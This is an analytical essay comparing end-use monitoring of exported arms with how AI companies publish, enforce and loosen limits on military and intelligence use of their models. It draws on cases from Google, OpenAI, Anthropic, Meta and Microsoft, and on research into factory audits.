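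Cloud providers have good reasons to promise privacy. Hospitals, law firms and newspapers store confidential files with them, and many would leave if the providers searched those files for violations. Foreign governments also worry that an American company able to read their files might have to hand them over to American authorities.

Journalists had made no such promise to the ministry and could talk to people who knew what the system was for. The Guardian's sources included Microsoft employees and members of Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft's first review had also interviewed dozens of employees, but employees may tell a reporter anonymously things they would not tell a company lawyer. Some may have been legally barred from answering, because an Israeli security clearance can forbid its holder to discuss a project even with a manager abroad. Microsoft did not say this had happened,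 but its decision to re-examine how it manages clearances suggests it saw a problem.

AI companies can see much more of what their ordinary customers do. OpenAI could describe the Chinese operators' plans in detail because the operators had uploaded their own work reports to ChatGPT. It could also see more of what a scammer in Cambodia was doing than Microsoft could see of a military intelligence agency's activity. Large customers can negotiate for privacy or buy a service that includes it as standard, so a provider may know least about the customers who could do the most harm.

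A provider could learn more without reading every file by asking a customer to explain an unusually large store of data and comparing the explanation with the customer's use of other services. For example, it could ask why an agency that claims to keep security video runs huge amounts of speech transcription. If the answers were unconvincing, an independent reviewer with a security clearance could inspect a sample. The customer would have to agree to this in the contract, and judging by Nimbus, a government with several suppliers to choose from might refuse.

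Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel is easier to introduce because it does not need the customer's consent. It could also alert the company to a concern before a newspaper reports it. But employees will use the channel only if they trust Microsoft to protect them and act on their reports, and those with security clearances may still be unable to speak.

Insiders continue to take their evidence elsewhere. In December 2026 Microsoft faced a privacy complaint in the Netherlands from two advocacy groups, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The groups say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. Their complaint is about the privacy of the people in the data, not the privacy of the customer storing it, which Microsoft protects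 by promising not to look at the data.

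## Checking use after delivery: evidence from arms end-use monitoring

Microsoft could not look inside the Israel Ministry of Defense's files because it had promised not to. The United States, by contrast, makes foreign buyers of its weapons accept inspections as a condition of the sale. Congress has required end-use monitoring of American arms since 1996, so there is a long record of what a right to inspect achieves. Inspectors mostly check where a weapon is, and learn much less about what the buyer used it for.

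### What the buyer promises

A government that buys arms from the Pentagon signs a contract called a letter of offer and acceptance. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Pentagon's arms sales manual, lists the buyer's promises. The buyer agrees to use the arms only for their intended purpose, to guard them about as well as the United States would, and not to pass them to anyone outside its government without written American consent. It also agrees to let American officials observe how it uses the arms and to give them the information they need.

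The permitted purposes are broad. If a contract names no purposes, the law allows uses such as internal security, legitimate self-defence and stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Nearly every government at war says it is defending itself. The penalty set out in law is severe. A buyer that the president or Congress finds in substantial violation can receive no more American arms until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the buyer's assurance that it will not happen again.

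Two programmes check these promises. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers government-to-government sales, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers arms that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers under an export licence. Blue Lantern officials can check a buyer before licensing, before shipment or after delivery, so part of their work is screening, like the Commerce Department's checks on chip buyers. The office that manages Blue Lantern also writes the State Department's export policy, while a separate office handles enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

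### Inspecting a missile

Golden Sentry has two levels of monitoring. Routine monitoring applies to almost everything. American military staff at the embassy watch for problems when they visit bases for other reasons, and must record at least one check every quarter. In one country, an official noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the buyer had moved them to a unit without permission. Enhanced monitoring applies to sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices.

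Suppose a country buys 200 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. American security specialists first inspect the depot, because the Pentagon may deliver the missiles only to a site it has certified. The Pentagon enters each serial number in a database before shipment. Every year, embassy staff inspect the depot using a security checklist and read the serial number of every missile. They can also check the seals on the containers. One official told GAO that if he found a broken seal, he examined the missile for tampering. The country must report any missile it fires, and the staff then mark that missile as expended.

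Teams from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency also visit to assess the buyer and the embassy. The buyer knows about the visits well in advance.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Start of the fiscal year | The agency publishes its schedule, and the embassy tells the buyer |
| 90 days before the visit | The agency tells the embassy which items it wants to see |
| 80 to 70 days before | Embassy staff locate the items and propose sites |
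| 15 days before | The embassy confirms access with the buyer |
| During the visit | The team reviews records, inspects storage and checks serial numbers |
| Within 15 working days after | The team submits ratings, from "outstanding" to "unsatisfactory" |
| Within 90 days of the report | The embassy reports what it has done about any problems |

Three months' notice does little to weaken an inventory check, because a buyer that has lost a missile can't easily get another with the same serial number. It would weaken a search for evidence of forbidden use much more, because the buyer would have time to remove the evidence. If the Pentagon suspects a particular violation, it can order a faster "focused" assessment, but inspectors still need to arrange their travel with the country they suspect.

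The inspections can be uneven. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Transferred to U.S. Southern Command* (2025), which examined checks in Latin America, recommended clearer checklists and detailed guidance on how staff should verify each security requirement.

### What an inventory leaves out

A perfect inspection might show that 190 of the 200 missiles are in the depot and that the country reported firing the other ten, but not what those ten hit. Pentagon officials told GAO that Golden Sentry is designed to verify that the buyer still has the equipment and is protecting it, not how the buyer uses it. They said they relied mainly on outside reports to learn of misuse, but they had not considered looking into the reports that GAO found while preparing *Northern Triangle* (2022), which covers El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. Guatemalan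 officials had allegedly misused American jeeps several times over three years, and in one case the Pentagon concluded that they had sent the jeeps to intimidate US embassy staff. American agencies did not record most of the allegations, so they could not look for a pattern.

The war in Yemen is a far more serious example. A Saudi-led coalition that included the United Arab Emirates began fighting the Houthi movement there in 2015. By the end of the 2021 fiscal year, the Pentagon had administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to the two countries, mostly arms and training that they bought. The UN estimates that the coalition had carried out about 23,000 air strikes by August 2021, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians. UN investigators described dozens of strikes in detail, including some that hit people at weddings, funerals and hospitals. Yet GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found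 that the Pentagon had not reported any potential unauthorised use of American equipment by either country, and that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any.

American officials did investigate unauthorised transfers. In 2020 they examined allegations that the Emirates had given American armoured vehicles to its partners in Yemen. They also carried out a special inspection over a claim that Saudi Arabia had dropped two anti-tank missiles from the air in 2015 and lost control of them. They carried out no such inspection in response to thousands of air strikes.

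Officials gave GAO several reasons. They had no mechanism to track how buyers used equipment, and thought one would be extremely hard to build because the buyers are sovereign states that control access to the information. Neither department had defined "misuse", and officials at both said that harm to civilians would not necessarily count. That is legally correct, because the law of war does not forbid every attack that kills civilians, but it means that somebody has to examine each strike to judge whether it was misuse. The American staff in Saudi Arabia who prepared new sales generally did not consider how the country had used the equipment it had already bought.

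The United States also influenced the war in ways that did not depend on counting missiles. It paused some munitions sales, stopped refuelling coalition aircraft and trained Saudi officers to reduce civilian harm. A US Air Force command judged that Saudi forces had made clear and substantial progress by early 2019.

Blue Lantern has a similar emphasis. Officials started more than 390 checks in the 2025 fiscal year and closed more than 350, and 27 per cent of the closed checks were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The share was more than a third the year before, according to the same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose whom to check, so neither figure describes arms buyers in general.

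The most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, which played a part in 55 cases, up from 32. That is more than half of the unfavourable results, which numbered about 95 (27 per cent of 350). The other leading reasons were bad information about a foreign company, doubts about whether the buyer had ordered or received the goods, doubts about whether the company existed, and insecure storage. Misuse of a weapon is not on the list, although some of the bad information may have concerned it.

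The political scientist Jen Spindel argues that monitoring should cover how buyers use arms, and that the United States should act when buyers violate human rights or kill many civilians. The Pentagon's manual already has a somewhat similar requirement in a few cases. Embassy staff are supposed to know how a buyer uses cluster munitions and white phosphorus in its operations, and to report any sign that the buyer is breaking the terms.

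Checks on custody are still worth making. An anti-aircraft missile that reaches a terrorist group could bring down an airliner, and a buyer that expects a yearly count has a good reason not to sell one. Inspectors can also establish whether a missile is in a depot, whereas honest lawyers may disagree about whether an air strike was self-defence. But a country that guards its bombs carefully can pass every inspection even if it drops them on a hospital, because the checks cover only part of what the buyer promised.

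### After someone reports a violation

When staff do report a problem, the State Department often fails to resolve it. By February 2025 the Pentagon had a list of 158 incidents, most of which it had reported to the department since 2019. Officials had closed 105 of them, but for 73 of those the list contained no clear finding on whether the buyer had broken its promises. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with the department for more than three years.

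The individual cases are worse than one would expect from the totals. In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on the list. The official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated. Another official did not remember a report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

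Staff may also hesitate to report problems. A Pentagon official said colleagues might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the buyer. The legal penalty may add to this reluctance, because a formal finding against an ally could end arms sales that both governments want. While 12 incidents that GAO selected were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. The State Department has reported only three violations to Congress since 2019.

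In one case, the Pentagon reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department concluded that this was not a violation because the sale contract, called a letter of offer and acceptance, had not clearly limited how the buyer could use the aircraft. The department then told the embassy to clarify the requirements.

But a confirmed violation can have consequences. After one unauthorised transfer, the department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

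### Counting weapons during a war

Inspectors did not keep up with wartime arms deliveries to Ukraine. The Pentagon is supposed to make an initial inventory of sensitive items within 90 days of their arrival. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by 2 June 2023, inventories were overdue for items worth $1.005 billion, or 59 per cent of the $1.699 billion total. The Pentagon's database was also inaccurate.

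An overdue inventory does not mean that a weapon is missing. The Independent's *US failed to track $1bn in arms shipments to Ukraine, watchdog says* noted that the inspector general had not tried to find out whether anyone had diverted the equipment. Many of the weapons were at the front, which American staff could not safely visit.

The Pentagon responded by letting Ukraine do some of the counting. Under its 2022 rules, American staff record every serial number before a shipment enters the war zone, and the buyer's forces can then report on the items, for example with approved barcode scanners. The database marks these items "Observed by Partner Nation", so a reader can tell that no American made that check. Self-reporting works best if the buyer wants to comply, and Ukraine had strong reasons to, since any scandal over missing weapons would have endangered its supply.

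The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) was the fifth in its series. According to The Intercept (2025), follow-up reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff and raised compliance rates. More inspectors and better tools can therefore clear a backlog of inventories, even during a war.

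### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 6 February 2026, President Trump signed an order to use arms sales to expand American industry. The order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the War Department 90 days to write clear criteria for enhanced monitoring and required the State, War and Commerce departments to set up a group to coordinate their checks. It also asked for a plan to reduce the "onerous" process by which buyers get permission to pass American arms to others. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* concludes that most of these instructions imply less regulation.

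The new criteria followed on 13 May. Under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), a general, admiral or senior civilian must endorse each recommendation from the armed services to put an item under enhanced monitoring. They must consider whether its loss would give away important American technology, compromise encrypted communications, or let terrorists obtain a weapon that is easy to carry and hide. The criteria do not include the likelihood that the buyer itself will misuse the item.

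Progress on GAO's recommendations about use has been slower. In August 2023 the State Department adopted a procedure for reviewing reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. By June 2026 the Pentagon had updated its handbook to cover allegations about equipment outside Golden Sentry, but it had not completed GAO's broader 2022 recommendation to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how equipment is used and to plan how to fix any gaps. Officials told GAO that a study of the programme's scope had finished in 2025, but in December of that year they said they were still arranging such a study.

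### Swiss and German inspections

Switzerland and Germany run much smaller programmes. Switzerland gave itself the right to inspect exported arms in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. Swiss officials make a few visits a year to check that the buyer still has the weapons. In Lebanon in 2019, they found only nine of the 40 rifles and submachine guns that Switzerland had supplied for an official's guards. Switzerland then stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon.

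Germany announced a trial of similar inspections in 2015 and made its first visit, to India, in 2017. Its programme covers small arms and certain other firearms sold to countries outside the EU and NATO. German inspectors also compare serial numbers with delivery records.

Like Golden Sentry, both programmes check whether the buyer still has the weapons, and a few visits a year can cover only a small share of exports. But Switzerland's response in Lebanon was quick and easy to understand. The weapons were few, the buyer was a minor customer and the guns were clearly missing, which all helped. An American official deciding whether a Saudi air strike was lawful had none of these advantages.

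### The ammunition Germany could not pass on

The best evidence that a limit on exported arms can change what happens comes from a case with no inspection. In 2022 Germany sent Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft tanks, which were useful against Russian drones. Germany also wanted to send about 12,400 rounds of 35-millimetre ammunition that it had bought from Switzerland years earlier, but it had promised not to pass the ammunition on without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused that spring and again in November, because its law and its policy of neutrality do not allow arms exports to a country at war.

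Germany kept its promise even though its army had already retired the Gepard and did not need more of this ammunition. It could hardly have sent the rounds in secret, and as a major arms exporter it relies on other countries to keep the same kind of promise. In January 2023, for instance, Poland asked Germany for permission to give its German-made Leopard tanks to Ukraine.

The refusal hurt Ukraine, which was short of ammunition while Russia was attacking its power stations. A Gepard's two guns can together fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, so 12,400 rounds would last one tank about 11 minutes of continuous fire, which is a long time for a weapon that shoots in short bursts.

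The limit was also temporary. The German company Rheinmetall set up a new production line in Germany and won an order for 300,000 rounds in early 2023, about 24 times the amount Switzerland had blocked. The first deliveries arrived that September. Switzerland delayed the forbidden use by well over a year and gave Germany a reason to make the ammunition domestically.

German and Dutch politicians called for buying less from Switzerland. Swiss arms exports fell by 27 per cent in 2023, to about 700 million francs, although the end of a large order from Qatar explains part of the drop. In December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to loosen the rules for a group of mostly Western countries, and opponents set out to force a referendum.

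### The missiles Ukraine could not fire into Russia

The United States limited how Ukraine could use American weapons. President Biden wanted to avoid a direct war with a nuclear power, so when the United States began sending Ukraine guided rockets in June 2022, Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia. The Wall Street Journal reported that December that the Pentagon had also secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire longer-range missiles. In 2023 the United States supplied such missiles, called ATACMS, but only for use inside Ukraine's borders, including the territory that Russia occupied.

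In May 2024 Russian troops attacked the Kharkiv region from just across the border, where Ukraine was not allowed to hit them with American rockets. Biden then permitted strikes near the border, and in November he extended the permission to ATACMS missiles. Ukraine had had these missiles for more than a year, and it fired them into Russia within days of getting permission, which suggests that the limit had been holding it back.

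The Pentagon later reimposed the limit. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the department had for months used a review procedure to block ATACMS strikes on Russia. Ukraine announced new ATACMS strikes inside Russia that November.

Ukraine complied partly because it needed more missiles and relied on American intelligence to find targets. In March 2025 the United States suspended both military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week, which showed how much it could withhold. A violation would also have been easy to detect, because a missile leaves a crater and fragments that Russia would have displayed. When Russian fighters allied with Ukraine raided the Belgorod region in May 2023, photographs of American-made armoured vehicles appeared almost immediately.

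The United States also had more leverage than a company usually has, because it could respond to a violation by withholding any of its support for Ukraine, from air defence to diplomatic backing. A company can usually withdraw only its own product, and its customer may be the government that regulates it.

American and Ukrainian officials disagreed about whether the limit did more good than harm. American officials argued that long-range strikes risked escalation and would achieve little, since Russia had moved many of its aircraft out of range. Ukrainian officials replied that the limit gave Russia safe places to gather troops and launch attacks. The limit's benefit is much harder to estimate than its harm, because nobody can observe whether earlier permission would have led to escalation.

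Like Germany, Ukraine looked for substitutes. It built long-range drones, which destroyed a large ammunition depot at Toropets in September 2024, and then its own cruise missiles. These weapons carried no American conditions. Turkey had done something similar after the 1970s embargo, but Ukraine needed only a few years.

### Inspecting a model

An AI supplier could borrow some of these methods, but an inventory relies on each weapon being in only one place at a time. If someone copies a model, the original stays where it was, so a yearly count would not reveal the copy.

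| | Exported missile | Model on the developer's servers | Model on the customer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking custody | Inspectors count serial numbers | The developer keeps the model | A count cannot reveal a copy |
| Evidence of use | Craters, fragments and witnesses | Requests, if the developer may read them | Requests, if the customer records and shares them |
| What the customer still needs | Spare parts, more missiles, targeting data | The service itself | New versions and technical support |

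Inspectors could count servers instead of copies of the model, since large models need expensive hardware that has serial numbers. They could also require the hardware to run only copies with a valid digital signature. These checks might show that a model had stayed on an approved system, but inspectors would learn no more about how it was used than they learn about missile use by inspecting a depot.

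Outsiders are also less likely to notice a forbidden use of a model than of a weapon. News and social media alerted American officials to 12 of the 158 incidents on the Pentagon's list, and UN investigators could examine bomb damage in Yemen. If an agency uses a model to search the phone records of a million people, the search leaves no visible damage, and those people may never find out. An insider might tell a journalist, as happened with Unit 8200, but a supplier can't rely on that.

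In one respect, though, software is easier to monitor than weapons, because a computer system can log every request, the account that made it and the answer, while a rifle keeps no record of its targets. The main difficulties are getting permission to read the log and knowing enough about the context to judge it. The published excerpts of the Pentagon's AI contracts give no outside inspector that permission, although the United States requires foreign armies to let US officials observe how they use American weapons.

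Arms buyers' dependence on their suppliers has only a partial parallel in AI. A customer that uses a hosted model needs the supplier every day, much as Ukraine needed American targeting data, but it may be able to switch to a rival's model in weeks. A customer with its own copy can keep using it indefinitely without the supplier. The copy will fall behind newer models, which gives the supplier some influence over a customer that wants the best available, but a surveillance programme that already works may not need an upgrade.

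The Swiss and American limits also required Germany and Ukraine to ask before they acted, so the supplier did not have to discover a violation afterwards. An AI developer could similarly require consent before a customer moves a model to a new network, gives it to another agency or connects it to a weapon. These events are infrequent and involve engineers and paperwork, so they are harder to hide than a single prompt. The customer could still break the rule, but its officials would know they were doing so.

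## Whether companies keep the limits they publish

Inspections, monitoring and technical limits work only while the supplier wants to enforce the restriction. A company can easily drop a limit in its published policy, because it made the promise to the public in general, and customers have little reason to defend a rule that restricts them. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military or intelligence work.

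A company that cared only about money would keep a limit as long as the sales it gave up were worth less than the trouble that dropping the limit would cause with staff, customers and the press. Both change over time, as Google's record shows.

### Google, from Maven to classified networks

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned the following month. The Quint reported that Google then decided not to renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

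On 7 June 2018 Google published AI principles with a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the list would have excluded Maven, because software that labels objects in drone footage could count as an analyst's tool or as something that directly helps to injure people.

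In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, and a contract that had been worth a few million dollars to Google grew into a $13 billion programme, according to The Next Web. In the earlier formula, s was probably close to 1. Google's staff no longer contributed to the project, but no public evidence shows that their protest stopped the Pentagon from using AI in the way they objected to. Maven's growth did show Google's managers how large a market they had left to a competitor.

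Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. *Responsible AI*, the company's blog post announcing the new principles, said that billions of people now used AI and that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks for it. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which Google believed democracies should lead. Google said it would now assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweighed the risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

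These are reasons to revise a set of principles, but they do not explain why Google no longer wanted to rule out weapons. The post did not mention that Google had dropped the pledge. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office complained that the closest the post came to mentioning the change was a vague commitment to developing AI responsibly. A year later, Google (2026) wrote that it had updated the principles to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

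The Pentagon then began using Google's Gemini models on unclassified systems in December 2025 and on classified networks, for "any lawful government purpose", in April 2026. Hundreds of employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, had signed a letter against classified work, but this time management did not back down. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that management told staff Google "proudly" works with the US military.

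A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining power, and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff once used to organise. Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on one company was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

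Some staff resigned. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director left in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, left in October because of the company's military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a BBC report based on interviews with several DeepMind workers, some of whom had recently resigned. Alex Turner, who had publicly criticised the deal, also left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recalls Demis Hassabis, a co-author of the 2025 blog post, insisting that Google's principles "haven't changed". The published text had clearly changed, but Hassabis may have meant the general aim of weighing benefits against risks, which appears in both versions.

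Yet two months before it signed the classified deal, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for software that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It had already advanced in the contest when it told the government on 11 February 2026 that it would not continue. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review.

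Google therefore seems to have kept part of its weapons limit internally a year after it stopped publishing one. That limit may now depend on a distinction in the 2025 blog post, where Google wrote that it would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available general-purpose technology. A voice controller for drones is custom work, while Gemini is a general product. This distinction keeps Google's engineers from building weapons, but it may not prevent much harm, because a customer with a general model and permission for any lawful use can build many custom tools itself.

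### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

The other three companies loosened their policies before Google did.

| Change | Before | After | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Bans harming people, including by developing or using weapons | The press noticed |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No announced exceptions for governments | Selected agencies may use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | A company post |
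| Meta, November 2024 | Banned Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries" | US defence agencies and their contractors may use it | A company post |

OpenAI's removal of its ban on "military and warfare" uses went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it two days later, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. In The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), a spokesperson said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI hoped to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Both explanations may be true, but "military and warfare" was already clear, so only the second explains why OpenAI removed the phrase. A week after the change, news reports revealed that OpenAI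 was working on software for the Pentagon (Fortune, 2024).

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised flexibility and legal compliance, although developing weapons is often legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the policy allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as the company did not work on weapons, narrowly defined.

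Meta gave a fuller explanation in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), which argued that the world would probably settle on a standard for open AI models, as it had with the Linux operating system, and that democracies would be better off if the standard was American rather than Chinese. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and that Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Since Llama was free to download, Meta probably stood to gain more from wider adoption and better relations with the government than from direct sales.

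Deccan Herald reported that Meta allowed military agencies to use Llama as an exception to its acceptable use policy, so the ban on military use still applied to everyone else. Assaad (2024) wrote in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision appeared to violate the policy and created a moral dilemma for everyone who used Llama.

Anthropic said it was adapting its terms to governments' needs and legal powers. Its exceptions allowed agencies, for example, to look for covert sabotage campaigns or to warn of military action early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. The exceptions applied only to models at level 2 of the company's risk scale. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons, but by January 2026 its Pentagon terms allowed offensive cyber operations. It had loosened its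 limits considerably since 2024, but it refused to drop the last two even when the Pentagon threatened its business.

### When policy and practice come apart

Organisation theorists use the term decoupling for the separation of formal policy from everyday practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt rules because outsiders expect them to. If a rule gets in the way of the work, managers can keep it on paper, ignore it in practice, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference.

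OpenAI's old ban on military use may have been an example of decoupling. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, even as the Pentagon's interest in its products grew. Some of the custom chatbots that users had built with ChatGPT suggested that American military staff were already using it to speed up paperwork. If so, the 2024 revision brought the policy closer to practice. Decoupling can also leave a company's practice stricter than its policy, as when Google left the drone contest after removing its weapons pledge.

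The strongest evidence on whether published codes change practice comes from clothing and shoe factories. Nike adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in the 1990s, after years of criticism over pay and working conditions. In *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) analysed audits of more than 800 of these suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005 to find out whether checking factories against the code improved conditions and strengthened enforcement of workers' rights.

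Monitoring alone achieved little, despite Nike's substantial efforts. Conditions improved considerably more when Nike also helped factories schedule their work and raise their quality and efficiency. A factory that plans badly, or receives a late change to an order, may need illegal overtime to meet its deadline, and an audit does not give it more time. The study was not an experiment, so the factories that received help may already have been more willing to improve.

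Buyers can also reward compliance. Distelhorst and Locke found in *Does Compliance Pay* that factories that began to meet the standards received about 4 per cent more in orders on average. The increase came mainly from clothing, an industry that campaigners had targeted for years. But many factories that broke the rules kept supplying international buyers.

An AI company creates a similar conflict if it forbids certain uses while rewarding sales staff for every large contract. It could reduce the conflict by paying no commission on sales that need an exception to its policy, or by offering a permitted product that meets most of the customer's needs. But it has less power over its customers than Nike had over the factories, because the customers pay the AI company, whereas Nike paid the factories and could take its orders elsewhere. Monitoring alone would therefore probably achieve less for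 an AI company than the modest results at Nike.

### Signs of a working limit

A limit is reputational if the company keeps it mainly for appearance and would drop it once keeping it hurt the business. Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, but they can look for conduct that would be hard to explain if the limit were only for show.

Refusing revenue is perhaps the best sign that a company keeps its limits, because it costs the company money. The strength of that sign depends on how much revenue the company refused and how likely it was to receive it. Google's cloud business had a $240 billion backlog of orders in April 2026, so even the whole $100 million drone prize would have added only about 0.04 per cent, and Google might have won nothing. JEDI was a bigger sacrifice, but Google also lacked certifications for it, so it is hard to know how much of the decision was due to its principles.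 A company can also refuse a conspicuous project while selling the same customer something less conspicuous.

Enforcement is stronger evidence that a company keeps its limits when the company risks losing a large customer. Anthropic's 11.4 million account closures in half a year are weaker evidence than Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to a defence ministry, because losing one small account hardly affects a company's income. Customer complaints can also be evidence. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's usage policy, which suggests that the policy was affecting their work. But such complaints can also improve a company's image. A company may also enforce its rules only after the press has exposed a violation, and a lack of reported enforcement is hard to interpret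 because a supplier of classified systems might be unable to disclose it.

An outside audit can reveal violations that a company would prefer to ignore, but its value depends heavily on who does it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory was paying them or when they had visited it before. Audits can also measure the wrong things. Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican factories that made similar clothes for Nike and had similar audit scores, but one paid better, required less overtime and gave workers more say. An auditor might likewise confirm that an AI supplier has a policy, a review board and a classifier without testing whether they stop a forbidden use.

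Advance notice of changes gives staff and customers time to object. OpenAI gave none in 2024, and Google announced new principles without pointing out what it had removed. Anthropic has publicly explained some changes to its general policy, such as an added section on attacks on computer systems. But announcing a change is easy, especially when it makes a rule stricter, and the notice may cover only the public policy. Anthropic reserves the right to negotiate different restrictions with governments, so someone who follows every published revision could still miss a change in the terms for its most powerful customers.

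Finally, someone inside the company needs the power to stop a sale. Google's ethics review seems to have had this power over the drone contest. Turner spent two months trying to prevent the classified deal but had no power to stop it, and he writes that nobody evaluated the framework he proposed. A review board can mislead outsiders if it sees only small projects, if executives can overrule it in private, or if its members expect to lose their jobs for saying no. Its record is more informative than its formal powers. A board that has examined 200 sales and stopped none may have no real authority, although it may also be that none of the sales needed stopping.

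These signs are most convincing when a company keeps a limit despite facing a large loss. A company may be sincere about a limit that nobody has yet offered it money to break, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Changing a limit honestly

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a limit. Between Google's 2018 pledge and its removal, Russia invaded Ukraine, drones became central to the fighting, and AI turned from a specialised research field into a general product. Someone who opposed military AI in 2018 might reasonably have decided since then that democracies needed it for defence. Keeping an outdated rule can also cause problems. A blanket ban on military use can block cybersecurity or medical work, and a ban that the company does not enforce misleads the public more than a narrower one that it does enforce.

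However, all four revisions made it easier for the companies to work with governments that had money to spend and influence over them. If the companies had only been responding to what they learned about the risks, some of their changes should have tightened the limits, and a few did. In 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership and lost customers as a result, and in November 2026 OpenAI again required approval for national security use. The cases above are also a biased sample, because companies that keep their limits rarely make the news.

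An honest change of mind is easier to believe when the company states which limit it is removing, explains what has changed since it adopted the limit, and says what it will still refuse. Neither Meta in its 2024 post nor Google in its 2025 post named the limit it was loosening. Their reasons may have been sincere, but the omission makes those reasons harder to assess.

A company's motives also matter less if enough people are watching and can penalize it for breaking its word, since even a company that wants only to look responsible may then behave responsibly. Google decided not to renew the Maven contract because of pressure from its employees, before it had published any AI principles. In 2026 OpenAI faced dissent from staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation over its Pentagon agreement, according to Nolan. Within days it had added wording on domestic surveillance.

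This kind of pressure can fade. Employees who resign in protest can no longer object from inside, and customers may stop paying attention once every large supplier has accepted the same terms. The pressure lasts longer if it produces an enforceable commitment. In April 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people, most of them clothing workers. Short and colleagues describe how intense pressure then led many global retailers to sign a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on making their suppliers' factories safer. The agreement bound the retailers for five years, even after public attention had moved on.

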